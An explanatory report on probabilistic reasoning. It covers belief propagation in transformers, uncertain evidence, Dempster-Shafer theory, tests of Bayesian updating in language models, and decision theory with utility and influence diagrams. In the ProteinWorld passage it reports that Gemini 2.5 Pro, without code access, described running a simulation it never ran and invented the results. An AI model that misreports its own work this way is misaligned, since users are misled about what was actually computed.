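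The proofs concern transformers whose feed-forward step uses the *sigmoid*, a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Two incoming beliefs m₀ and m₁ give the new belief

σ(w₀ logit(m₀) + w₁ logit(m₁) + b)

where σ is the sigmoid, logit(m) is the logarithm of the odds m / (1 − m), and w₀, w₁ and b are weights set in training. With w₀ = w₁ = 1 and b = 0, this multiplies the odds of the two inputs, as the clinic's doctor did with fever and test result. Coppola proved three things, and checked the proofs with the proof assistant Lean:

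- With specially constructed weights, a sigmoid transformer performs exact belief propagation on any network made of two-variable tables. If the network is a tree, enough passes give the correct probability at every node.
- A sigmoid transformer that gives exact answers for all inputs on such a network must have those weights.
- Any sigmoid transformer, with any weights, performs one round of "weighted" belief propagation per layer on a graph implicit in the network.

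The claim in the title rests on the last result, which has the least content. Coppola calls its proof "definitional". The nodes of the implicit graph are positions in the text, its links are the attention pattern, and its tables are whatever the feed-forward weights are, so the match holds by construction. The theorem does not require the numbers to be probabilities of anything in the world. Weights other than 1 also break the rule that makes Pearl's method correct. If w₀ = 2, the network counts the first message twice and turns a belief of 80 percent into 94 percent before it receives any other evidence.

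Even the exact formula assumes that belief starts at 50 percent. At the clinic, a patient has a 31 percent chance of infection given only a fever and a 50 percent chance given only a positive test. The formula combines these into 31 percent, but the correct probability given both is 80 percent. The formula works if each input measures only the strength of its own evidence and the prior is a separate input. Coppola also describes the gathering step as collecting the neighbours' current beliefs. Pearl's rule requires messages that leave out the recipient's own contribution, so collecting whole beliefs is safe only where information flows in one direction.

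Language models generally use functions other than the sigmoid, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Coppola makes a weaker claim about these functions, writing that "Compatibility is not identity." In the main experiment, a transformer with about 5,000 parameters learned to compute the probabilities in random two-variable networks, with an average error of 0.00075. Because the transformer used ReLU, the experiment shows that training can find the right answers but not that the transformer reaches them by passing Pearl's messages.

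Coppola also ran ordinary belief propagation, without a transformer, on 500 random networks with one or two loops and three to six variables. It converged every time, with an average error below 0.004 for every type of network. The table entries were random numbers between 0.1 and 1, which rules out very strong dependencies. The error is larger, 0.045, in the sprinkler loop, where the pavement is always wet after rain.

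None of the experiments examined a language model, so whether one represents anything like a Bayesian network of the world remains an open question. The paper also argues that a transformer with the exact weights cannot "hallucinate" on a tree-shaped knowledge base. It defines hallucination as a belief that differs from the correct probability given that knowledge base, so if the tables are wrong, the transformer will give wrong answers without hallucinating in this sense.

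## Uncertain evidence and ignorance

Belief propagation starts from observed values, such as an alarm that sounded. But evidence often comes from someone who chose what to tell you or wasn't sure what they saw. Pearl discusses such cases in chapter 2. In later chapters, he asks whether a single probability can also express how little someone knows.

### The three prisoners

One of three prisoners, A, B and C, will be executed, each with probability 1/3, and the other two will go free. A persuades the jailer, who knows the outcome, to name another prisoner who will go free, and the jailer names B. A reasons that only he and C remain, so his risk has risen to 1/2. But the same reasoning would have given 1/2 if the jailer had named C, so A could have concluded that his risk was 1/2 without asking, which contradicts the initial 1/3.

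A's mistake is to condition on the fact that B will go free. What he observed is that the jailer *named* B, under rules that stopped the jailer from naming A. If C is the condemned man, the jailer has to name B. If B is, the jailer has to name C. Only if A is the condemned man can the jailer choose, and he then names B with some probability q. Bayes' rule gives

P(A condemned | jailer names B) = (1/3 × q) / (1/3 × q + 1/3 × 1) = q / (1 + q)

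If the jailer picks at random, q = 1/2, and A's risk stays at 1/3 while C's rises to 2/3. If he always names B when he can, q = 1 and A's risk is 1/2. If he avoids naming B whenever he can, q = 0 and A's risk is 0, because he would say "B" only if C were the one convicted. If A had instead asked, "Will B go free?" and heard "yes", the jailer would have had no choice to make, and A's risk would be 1/2.

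In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl imagines A asking a thousand jailers separately, none of whom knows about the others. They all name B. This would be very unlikely if they had been free to name C, so C is almost certainly the condemned man. With q = 1/2, even ten jailers who all name B bring A's risk down to 1 in 1,025. A has learned the same fact as before, that B will go free, but in a different way.

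In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer says the model is missing a *protocol*, a set of rules for what you might learn and when. Strictly speaking, he says, conditioning is legitimate only if the model includes one. Everyday information seldom comes with a protocol, and Shafer allows people to condition on it anyway if nobody chose it in a systematically biased way. The jailer's answer fails this test because A remains a suspect whatever the jailer says.

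### When the report itself is uncertain

Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, gives the example of a disease that 1 percent of people have. A test is positive for 90 percent of those who have the disease and 5 percent of those who don't. A clear positive raises belief in the disease to 15 percent, and a clear negative lowers it to 0.1 percent. But someone who reads the test in the dark may be only 80 percent sure that it is positive.

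Pearl's method for such reports is *virtual evidence*. It adds the report to the network as an extra child of the test result and treats that child as observed. All the method needs is λ(y), the relative probability of getting this report for each value y of the uncertain variable:

P(x | report) = Σ λ(y) P(x, y) / Σ λ(y) P(y), with both sums over y

*Jeffrey's rule*, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published in 1965 with the example of an observation by candlelight, starts from the new probabilities q(y) that the uncertain variable should have once you have taken the report in:

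P_new(x) = Σ q(y) P(x | y)

Both rules assume that the report bears on the disease only through the test result. If the person reading the test also noticed that the patient looked ill, neither formula is safe. Even when the assumption holds, the two rules give very different answers:

| | Virtual evidence | Jeffrey's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "80 percent sure" | The report is four times as likely if the test is positive | The test is now positive with probability 0.8 |
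| Belief that the test is positive | 19.9% | 80% |
| Belief in the disease | 3.1% | 12.3% |

The gap comes from the base rate. Only about 6 percent of tests are positive, so evidence that favours "positive" by four to one still leaves "negative" more likely. Jeffrey's rule replaces that base rate with 80 percent.

Each rule can reproduce the other's result. To get Jeffrey's result from virtual evidence, set λ(y) = q(y) / P(y). In the example, the report would have to be 64 times as likely after a positive test as after a negative one. To get the virtual evidence result from Jeffrey's rule, set q(y) = λ(y) P(y) / Σ λ(y) P(y). In the example, a likelihood ratio of four to one gives a positive test a probability of 19.9 percent. Munk, Mead and Wood (2022), in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, regard the conversion as a convenience for programmers and insist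 that the rules differ in meaning.

Suppose a second person looks at the same test and is 30 percent sure it is positive. Under Jeffrey's rule, the later report overrides the earlier one, so belief in the disease ends at 4.7 percent if the 30 percent report comes second and at 12.3 percent if it comes first. With virtual evidence, the likelihood ratios 4:1 and 3:7 multiply to 12:7, which gives 1.6 percent in either order. The order matters under Jeffrey's rule because q(y) is supposed to take everything into account, including earlier reports, and two people who haven't spoken to each other can't account for each other's reports.

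*Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (2013) objects that neither Jeffrey's rule nor virtual evidence truly revises beliefs, since when evidence conflicts, normally neither side completely overrides the other. The objection is fair for Jeffrey's rule, but with virtual evidence both readings of the test affect the final belief. *The Value of Uncertain Evidence* reports another advantage of virtual evidence, which is that someone who updates by it never expects to lose by taking a free uncertain report into account, provided the possible reports are mutually exclusive and cover every case.

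The choice of rule depends on what the 80 percent means. It is a q(y) if the technician has already taken into account that few tests are positive, and a λ(y) if it reflects only the faint line on the strip. Jacobs describes Jeffrey's rule as correcting one's beliefs and Pearl's as improving them, but admits that this guidance is vague.

Scientific measurements can have the same ambiguity. Munk and colleagues give the example of timing a falling ball at 0.5 ± 0.05 seconds. This could mean that the true time is probably within 0.05 seconds of 0.5, in which case Jeffrey's rule applies, or that the stopwatch reading scatters by 0.05 seconds around the true time, in which case virtual evidence applies. They think physicists often use virtual evidence where Jeffrey's rule would fit better.

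They also warn that Jeffrey's rule can contradict the model it updates, because there may be no source of reports that fits both the model and the probabilities given to the rule. If a technician only ever declared tests 80 or 20 percent likely to be positive, and those figures were right, at least 20 percent of all tests would be positive, but the model puts the share at about 6 percent. Virtual evidence can't contradict the model in this way, since one can always add another child to a network.

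### Leaving belief uncommitted

If A has no idea how the jailer chooses, he could assume that q = 1/2. *Dempster-Shafer theory*, on which Pathfinder's first version was loosely based, would instead let him leave part of his belief uncommitted. The statistician Arthur Dempster published the underlying ideas in 1967, and Shafer developed them into a theory of evidence in 1976.

Suppose that your neighbour Betty tells you a tree has fallen on your car, and you think that she is reliable with probability 0.9. If she is reliable, the tree fell. If she isn't, her word tells you nothing, and the tree may or may not have fallen. The theory therefore gives a *mass* of 0.9 to "it fell" and the other 0.1 to the set "it fell or it didn't". As Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, summarises the definitions:

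- The masses are non-negative numbers on sets of possibilities, and they add up to 1.
- The belief Bel(H) is the total mass of the sets that imply H. A *belief function* is any Bel that comes from masses in this way.
- The plausibility Pl(H) is 1 − Bel(not H).

Here Bel(fell) = 0.9, Bel(didn't fall) = 0 and Pl(fell) = 1. Probability would require the last 0.1 to go somewhere.

*Dempster's rule* combines independent pieces of evidence. It multiplies the mass of each set from one source by the mass of each set from the other, gives the product to their overlap, discards the pairs that have no overlap, and rescales what is left to add up to 1:

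m(S) = K Σ m₁(S₁) m₂(S₂), summed over pairs whose overlap is S

If another witness, reliable with probability 0.8, agrees with Betty, belief that the tree fell rises to 0.98, the same figure that MYCIN's formula gives for 0.9 and 0.8. If that witness contradicts Betty, the two can't both be reliable, so the rule discards that combination, with product 0.72. The remaining products are 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02. After rescaling, belief is 0.64 that the tree fell and 0.29 that it didn't, with 0.07 uncommitted.

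In the prisoners example, the theory assigns a mass of 1/3 to each possible verdict. If A is the condemned man, his 1/3 goes to the set "the jailer names B or the jailer names C", because nobody knows how the jailer would choose. When the jailer names B, the rule discards the verdict against B and rescales the other two. Belief and plausibility are then both 1/2 for A and for C, so there is no longer an interval between them to represent A's ignorance, as the theory intended.

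Huber's (2015) lecture slides, *Dempster Shafer*, compare Dempster's way of conditioning with one that treats belief and plausibility as the limits of an unknown probability. In the prisoners problem, the second method gives a range from 0 to 1/2, the same range that q / (1 + q) covers as q goes from 0 to 1. Dempster's rule gives the single value 1/2, the top of that range.

### Truth or provability

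Pearl explains that Bel(H) measures the probability that the evidence *proves* H. He imagines drawing one logical theory at random from a set, with probabilities given by the masses. Bel(H) is the chance that H follows from the theory drawn. Dempster's rule depends only on whether each theory is compatible with the evidence, not on how likely the jailer was to name B, so q never enters the calculation.

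A belief function measures how likely it is that the evidence proves a hypothesis, which is seldom what people want to know. Someone repairing a circuit wants to know how likely a component is to be faulty, not how likely it is that every other explanation has been ruled out. Pearl discusses an example in which one of three killers will strike, but nobody knows how the killer will be chosen. Each killer independently picks a gun with probability 0.2 or a knife with probability 0.8. Intuitively, the probability that the killer uses a gun is 0.2, because it is 0.2 for each of them. The belief function gives 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, the probability that all three picked guns, because only then is a gun certain to be used.

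He also found simple states of knowledge that no belief function can represent. Suppose you know that two coins are each fair but not whether their outcomes are linked. Each of the four combinations could then have a probability as low as zero, so each should get Bel = 0. But "the first coin lands heads", "the first lands tails", "the second lands heads" and "the second lands tails" each have probability 1/2. Since the single combinations get no mass, each of these four statements needs a mass of 1/2, and the masses add up to 2 instead of 1.

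Pearl looked for problems in which provability is the right question. For example, a construction manager might ask how likely shortages are to *force* a change in the design. But Dempster's rule would discard the scenarios in which no schedule works, and those are a real danger in construction.

### The defenders' replies

The journal that printed Pearl's criticism also published a discussion of it, and the defenders did not agree among themselves about the prisoners.

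Philippe Smets, who had developed his own version of the theory, accepted 1/2 as reasonable. He read belief as the probability that something happens whatever a hostile Nature does. Pearl objected that a cautious reading would also have to allow for a friendly Nature, and the friendliest jailer gives A a risk of 0. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade also accepted 1/2, reasoning that A began with three equally likely possibilities and now has two. Pearl answered that the two are no longer equally likely, because the jailer could have named C and didn't.

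Enrique Ruspini, John Lowrance and Thomas Strat argued that Dempster's rule does not apply, because the jailer's answer depends on the verdict. Pearl replied that evidence always depends on what it is evidence about, because otherwise it would be useless.

Shafer also thought that the rule does not apply, but for a different reason. He wanted to reserve it for "transitory" links, which hold for one piece of evidence, such as Betty's testimony, and not use it for "permanent" ones, such as the jailer's standing rules. Pearl could not find a workable test for telling the two apart. Since Shafer would not use the rule here, the puzzle does not count against his theory if one can say in advance when the rule is safe. Pearl asked for a precise criterion that would exclude the prisoner puzzle without excluding most practical uses.

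Shafer's more effective reply concerns Pearl's own solution. A may have no evidence for q = 1/2, and Shafer says that A then can't make a good Bayesian argument. In his view, people construct probabilities by comparing their situation to a game of chance with known odds, and sometimes the comparison is poor. Pearl agreed that people construct probabilities but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that a physicist who fails to measure an object's mass doesn't start to doubt that it has one, and that assuming a reasonable protocol, or trying several, is better than pretending there is none. The example of the thousand jailers supports him, because Shafer's theory gives A 1/2 no matter how many of them name B.

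Belief functions have survived the dispute. Pichon (2025), in *Introduction to belief functions*, lists applications in information fusion, risk analysis, medicine, defense and finance.

### How sure is a probability?

Most people would say that an ordinary coin lands heads with probability 1/2. They would hesitate over a coin made in a gambler's basement, but if they had to bet on it without knowing which way it might be loaded, they would still have to say 1/2. The two judgments feel different, and one could try to represent the difference with a probability of a probability. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, a reissue of a paper from the 1980s, argues that a causal network already contains this information.

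Following the statistician Bruno de Finetti, Pearl takes "I'm unsure about this probability" to mean "I can think of likely facts that would change it a lot". Suppose the gambler's coin is fair with probability 0.8, loaded to land heads 60 percent of the time with probability 0.1, and loaded to land heads 40 percent of the time with probability 0.1. The chance of heads then has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.002, both calculated from the same tables. An ordinary coin is so unlikely to be loaded that the variance is close to zero.

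Pearl also uses this idea to criticize the Dempster-Shafer theory. In his example, a defective machine makes 49 percent double-headed coins, 49 percent double-tailed coins and 2 percent fair ones. The model is completely specified, so belief functions give heads exactly 0.5 with no interval, which suggests that we should be confident in that number. But if a coin lands heads once, the probability of heads on its next toss rises to 99 percent. If it lands heads once and tails once, it must be fair, and we can then trust the 0.5.

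Pearl judges how sure you are of a probability by how much it could change if you learned other facts. He counts only the direct causes of the event and of whatever you have observed, and excludes the event's consequences. For example, if a hidden bell will ring exactly when a coin lands heads, hearing it would completely change your belief about the toss, but knowing about the bell doesn't make you any less sure that the coin is fair. In a case of suspected stomach cancer, other diseases that could explain the patient's complaints count. The patient's answers to future questions don't, so a patient's refusal to answer doesn't make the diagnosis any surer.

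This makes confidence depend on the direction of the arrows. If you reverse the arrow between the loading and the toss and adjust the tables, every probability stays the same, but the network now gives heads a probability of 0.5 with full confidence. Pearl accepts this because he thinks the direction records how the model's builder organises experience. But the probabilities alone then don't determine confidence, so someone who doubts the arrows has reason to doubt the measure.

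Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, another reissue of a 1980s paper, also thinks that a separate notation adds nothing. If you put weights on several candidate probability distributions, your probability for an event must equal the weighted average of theirs, or a clever opponent could win money from you. The choice with the best average result is then the same whether you keep the weights and distributions separate or merge them into one joint distribution. He concedes that looking only at the separate levels may lose information that the joint distribution contains.

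### Ranges instead of numbers

Neither argument helps if you have no basis for choosing the weights. For example, Hibshman and Weninger (2021) say in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* that you can't give the probability of 7 heads in 20 tosses if you know only that the coin is "not fair". The usual remedy is an "uninformative" prior, which is meant to favour no possibility over another, but they point out that such priors can seriously bias an analysis.

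Defenders of *imprecise probability* instead use a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions. The philosopher James Joyce compares it to a committee whose members hold different opinions. With a credal set, q could take any value from 0 to 1, giving a risk between 0 and 1/2.

This reflects our ignorance about the jailer but leads to strange behaviour. Before asking, A's risk was exactly 1/3. Afterwards it is somewhere between 0 and 1/2, whichever prisoner the jailer names. A therefore knows before he asks that the answer will make his belief vaguer, an effect called *dilation*. Another problem is *belief inertia*. If a committee's members hold every possible opinion about a coin, some of them are so stubborn that a hundred heads in a row barely changes their opinion, and the committee's range for the next toss stays as wide as it was at the start.

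Hibshman and Weninger try to fix both problems by defining credal sets over credal sets, at successively higher levels. They conjecture, with some support from simulations, that the highest levels converge to a uniform distribution over the lowest one. If so, their solution to having no prior amounts to using a particular prior, which partly supports Pearl's side.

### Do language models update by Bayes' rule?

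People now give large language models evidence in ordinary sentences and ask for a judgment. Several 2026 studies test whether the models revise their beliefs correctly.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeats a 2019 psychology experiment with GPT-4o and Claude. Each model's final probability agreed closely with the one that follows from its own prior and likelihoods. But 99 percent of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 96 percent of Claude's were infinite, meaning the model assigned the evidence zero probability under one of the hypotheses. Any prior then leads to certainty, so agreement is almost automatic. The "hypocrisy" is that Claude always gave the lowest possible fairness score to a person who made the same kind of Bayesian judgment.

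Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) ran much harder tests in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, published in October. They began with *Dutch books*, sets of bets that each look fair at someone's stated probabilities but together guarantee a loss. If you give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes that can't both happen, you will pay 1.10 for two tickets, at most one of which can pay 1. They asked three models about future events in 30 scenarios. When each question came in a separate conversation, in almost every comparison more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

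They then had models gather evidence step by step in two games:

- In *20 Questions*, the model has to identify one of 40 animals by asking yes-or-no questions. No correct probabilities exist for this, so the test compares the model's beliefs with what Bayes' rule gives for its own answers about each question and animal.
- *ProteinWorld* consists of invented worlds with eight kinds of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt includes the prior and every distribution, so the correct answer is known. Each of five worlds has each protein as the true answer once, which makes 40 runs.

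Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models tested ended both games assigning the true answer a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian player did. In one ProteinWorld example, Gemma 4 31B gave the two remaining candidates 64 and 36 percent, when the correct figures were 97 and 3. With reasoning, it gave exactly 97 and 3 and matched the ideal player throughout the simple version of the game.

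In a harder version, no formula gives the likelihoods, and the model has to estimate them by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but without access to code it described running a simulation and made up the results. With code, it wrote a correct program. These are its beliefs after two experiments in one example:

| Protein | Correct | Reasoning only | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|
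| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.266 |

When Filbry and colleagues told the model not to simulate, it gave Luminase and Somatoplexin a probability of exactly zero. This error is serious because no later evidence can raise a probability of zero.

As with BIRD and ANCHOR, stronger models may well do better. ProteinWorld also states how each observation is produced, so it tests whether a model can calculate, but not whether it can work out, as prisoner A must, why the jailer said what he said.

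### Training a model to update

Linlu Qiu and colleagues tried to use examples to teach language models to update their beliefs. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user, then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the user has fixed preferences that the assistant can't see. The team trained one copy of a model on the user's actual choices and another on the recommendations of a Bayesian program, which are sometimes wrong because the program has little evidence in the early rounds.

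Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues examined these models, mainly 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (2026). The copy trained on the program's guesses agreed with the Bayesian recommendation 84 percent of the time, against 69 percent for the copy trained on the right answers. The untrained model was near the one-third expected from chance. The comparison somewhat favours the first copy, which was trained to match the program it was tested against. Still, its errors look sensible. When it was wrong, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52 percent and the worst choice 17 percent, against 48 and 26 percent for the other copy. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either copy, as Bayes' rule requires.

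Correct answers alone don't show that a model holds beliefs and acts on them, so Tsvilodub and colleagues trained simple decoders, called *probes*, to read the assistant's beliefs about the user from the model's internal activations. The beliefs became readable in the middle layers of both trained copies, and the probes read them more accurately in the Bayesian one. The researchers then overwrote part of those activations with a pattern for a different belief, such as "this user wants cheap flights", and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The Bayesian copy responded correctly 77 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the other copy, which is close to chance.

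Transplanting the Bayesian copy's beliefs into the other copy raised that 52 percent to 61, so better beliefs account for only part of the difference. To isolate the rest, the team used the decoded beliefs to calculate the best flight explicitly. This calculation beat the Bayesian copy's own recommendations by only 2 percentage points but the other copy's by 9, so the other copy contained information that its recommendations didn't reflect.

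The training also did not produce anything like step-by-step updating. Agreement with the program fell from 84 to 56 percent when Tsvilodub and colleagues restricted the Bayesian copy to revising its belief round by round, and to 68 percent when they let it collect all the evidence at once instead.

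## From probabilities to decisions

Choosing an action requires preferences as well as probabilities. Suppose the chance of rain is 10 percent and you have to decide whether to take an umbrella. Zhang (1994), in *A Computational Theory of Decision Networks*, assigns a loss of 10 points to carrying the umbrella on a dry day, 100 to getting caught in the rain without it, and 0 to the other two results. The average loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9 points if you take the umbrella and 0.1 × 100 = 10 if you leave it, so taking it is the better choice. Someone who gives the same chance of rain but would lose only 50 points by getting wet should leave it at home.

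The main purpose of probabilities is to guide choices, so they "are not an end in themselves" (Grove, 2013). Grove was concerned that research on representing preferences was progressing more slowly than research on Bayesian networks.

### Lotteries and utility

Decision theorists call a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities a *lottery*. Zhang uses Howard Raiffa's example of an oil prospector, or "wildcatter", who has to decide whether to drill. Drilling loses $70,000 if the hole is dry (probability 0.5), earns $50,000 if it is wet (0.3) and earns $200,000 if it is soaking (0.2). Drilling is a lottery over these three amounts, and not drilling is a lottery that pays $0 for certain.

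The average return from drilling is $20,000, but a wildcatter whom a $70,000 loss would bankrupt might sensibly refuse. To measure how much he values each outcome, we assign the best one a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. We then ask him what probability of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, would be as good as walking away, and his answer is the utility of walking away. We find the utility of earning $50,000 the same way. If he answers 0.5 for walking away and 0.7 for $50,000, the expected utility of drilling is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.41, which is less than 0.5, so he should walk away. A richer wildcatter who cares only about average earnings would answer about 0.26 for walking away and 0.44 for $50,000. His expected utility from drilling is 0.33, so he should drill.

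An online textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, begins with a simple argument for this kind of averaging. A sensible rule should consider all the outcomes an act might have, not just the best, the worst or the most likely, and should give more weight to the more probable ones. That leaves open many ways of weighting. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that only expected utility satisfies four axioms about preferences between lotteries:

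- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, you prefer one or are indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if you prefer L to M and M to N, you prefer L to N.
- *Continuity*: if you prefer L to M and M to N, there is some probability p at which you are indifferent between M and a gamble that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.
- *Independence*: if you prefer L to M, you also prefer "L with probability p, otherwise N" to "M with probability p, otherwise N", for any N and any p above zero.

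Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A violates transitivity. They would pay a little to swap each item for the one they prefer, and would end up with the original item and less money.

The proof follows the same steps as the wildcatter's interview. By continuity, every outcome is as good as some gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and the outcome's utility is the chance of winning that gamble. By independence, you can replace each outcome in a lottery with its gamble without changing how good the lottery is. The whole lottery is then a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The chance of winning it is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility, which is the lottery's expected utility. You prefer the gamble with the better chance of winning, so the best lottery is the one with the highest expected utility.

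The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends of the utility scale is arbitrary. You can multiply all the utilities by a positive number, or add the same number to each, without changing any decision.

### Allais's objection

The economist Maurice Allais attacked the independence axiom in 1953. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with two separate choices to make, one between A and B and one between C and D:

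| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B, because they are reluctant to risk a certain million, and D over C, because 10 and 11 percent feel much the same. No assignment of utilities is consistent with both choices. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so they should not affect either choice. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B to D.

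Some reply that the axioms describe how people should choose, not how they do. The statistician Leonard Savage first gave the common answers, then laid the choices out as numbered tickets and decided that he had made a mistake. Others reply that the table leaves out part of the outcome. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million brings regret, so it is worse than getting nothing in D. If we count this as a separate outcome, choosing A and D is no longer inconsistent. But if any feeling about a choice can become part of the outcome, the axiom hardly rules anything out.

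A stronger reply is that such a person can lose money when they choose in stages. Suppose they prefer D to C, but would prefer the certain million to the gamble on $5 million if they learned that their ticket was between 1 and 11. Starting with C, they will pay a small fee to swap it for D. If their ticket then turns out to be between 1 and 11, they will pay again to swap back. They end up with what C would have given them, minus the fees. If they would instead prefer the gamble after learning this, they can lose money in the same way with A and B. Defenders of Allais answer that a person can make a plan and stick to it, but that person then has to refuse a swap they would prefer if they had no earlier plan.

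For a machine, whether its users want their choices to obey the axiom matters more than how often people break it. A program that maximizes expected utility cannot choose both A and D for a user who still wants them after studying the table.

### A guarantee of quality

Pearl opens his chapter on decisions with a section called "Rational Decisions and Quality Guarantees". No decision rule can guarantee a good outcome, since an oil wildcatter can make a sensible decision to drill and find a dry hole. But if a program maximizes expected utility, no other way of choosing from the same information does better on average, according to the program's own probabilities and utilities. This guarantee can be proved, whereas Pearl had complained that nobody could prove anything about how a large system of rules would behave.

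When a program handles many cases, you can observe the average outcome. In the clinic example from the start of the report, treating 1,000 feverish patients instead of none saves about 1,150 days in bed. When someone makes a decision only once, the long-run average gives little reason to maximize expected utility, so the case for doing so rests on the axioms.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model. If one patient in a thousand has the infection instead of one in ten, treating all 1,000 feverish patients leads to about 1,000 days in bed because of the side effects, while treating none leads to about 40. A program that still assumed one in ten would treat everyone, because that would maximize expected utility by its own figures.

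### Decision trees

The traditional way to lay out a decision is a *decision tree*, which shows the decision maker's choices and the events governed by chance in the order in which they happen. Raiffa's wildcatter can also pay $10,000 for a seismic test before deciding whether to drill. The test reports no structure underground, an open structure or a closed one. An expert supplies the probability of each report for each state of the hole:

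| | Dry | Wet | Soaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No structure | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Open structure | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Closed structure | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The tree needs these probabilities the other way round, because the wildcatter sees the report before he finds out about the oil. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each report and, after it, the probability of each state of the hole. You then solve the tree from the end back to the beginning. At each chance event, take the average of the branches. At each decision, keep only the best branch. If the wildcatter cares only about average earnings, the last decision looks like this, with the cost of the test included:

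| Report | Probability | Chance that the hole is dry | Drill | Don't drill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No structure | 0.41 | 73% | −$40,500 | −$10,000 |
| Open structure | 0.35 | 43% | $22,900 | −$10,000 |
| Closed structure | 0.24 | 21% | $77,500 | −$10,000 |

He should drill unless the test finds no structure. Averaging the best entry in each row gives $22,500 if he buys the test, compared with $20,000 if he drills without it, so he should buy the test.

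The order of calculation matters because the value of the test depends on how the wildcatter will use the report. If he would drill regardless of the result, he would waste $10,000 on the test.

This small problem already has 16 possible endings, and each further event multiplies that number. A tree also can't show independence. The test result depends on the oil only through the rock structure, but in the tree this fact is implicit in the probabilities.

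### Influence diagrams

An *influence diagram* avoids both problems by adding decisions and utility to a Bayesian network. Ron Howard, whose group was also trying to automate decision analysis, developed it with James Matheson. *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) presents it as a description that computers can process and that people "in all walks of life" can understand. The article existed only as a 1981 technical report until a journal printed it in 2005 (Horvitz, 2005, *From the Guest Editor*).

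The diagram has three kinds of node. *Chance nodes* are the variables of an ordinary Bayesian network. *Decision nodes* are choices, each with a list of alternatives but no probabilities. A *value node* gives the utility for each combination of its parents' values.

An arrow's meaning depends on the type of node it points to. An arrow into a chance node or a value node means dependence, as in a Bayesian network. An arrow into a decision node means that the decision maker knows the value of the variable at the arrow's tail when choosing. The wildcatter's diagram has arrows from oil to rock structure and from rock structure to test result. The decision to test also points to the test result, and both the decision to test and the test result point to the decision to drill. The utility depends on the oil and the two decisions. No arrow points to the decision to test, because the wildcatter makes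 it with no evidence.

The two meanings of the arrows are easy to confuse. Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* describes someone choosing a holiday activity after hearing a weather forecast. The arrows run from the weather to the forecast and from the forecast to the activity, but this doesn't mean that the traveller knows the weather or should consider only the forecast. A good choice takes account of everything in the diagram. A decision tree would have to put the forecast before the weather, but the diagram can keep the arrow from the weather to the forecast, the direction in which people find the probabilities easier to judge.

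Shachter also describes an expensive mistake that a diagram would have made visible. For years, the accepted model of bidding for a contract assumed that once you know your own bid, you learn nothing more about the contract's value from your competitors' bids. This assumption was hidden in the mathematics, and it cost oil companies many millions of dollars in leases on the Gulf Coast before three analysts found it in 1971. In their corrected model, every bid depends on the contract's true value, so winning is a sign that you have bid too much.

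### Cooper's example

Cooper (2013), in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams*, a reissue of a 1988 paper, solves a small diagram completely. You can think of A as a disease, B as a change it causes in the body and C as a finding that the doctor can observe. The arrows run from A to B and from B to C. The doctor sees C and chooses between two treatments, and the utility depends on the treatment and on A:

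- P(A) = 0.4
- P(B | A) = 0.8 and P(B | not A) = 0.1
- P(C | B) = 0.7 and P(C | not B) = 0.2
- Action 1 has a utility of 4 if A is true and −1 if not.
- Action 2 has a utility of −3 if A is true and 7 if not.

If the patient has the disease, the finding appears with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60. If not, it appears with probability 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.25. Overall, it appears with probability 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.39, so when the doctor sees it, belief in the disease rises from 0.4 to 0.24 / 0.39 = 0.615. Action 1 then has an expected utility of 0.615 × 4 − 0.385 × 1 = 2.08. Working out the other cases in the same way gives:

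| What the doctor knows | Belief in the disease | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finding is present | 0.615 | 2.08 | 0.85 |
| The finding is absent | 0.262 | 0.31 | 4.38 |
| Nothing about the finding | 0.400 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

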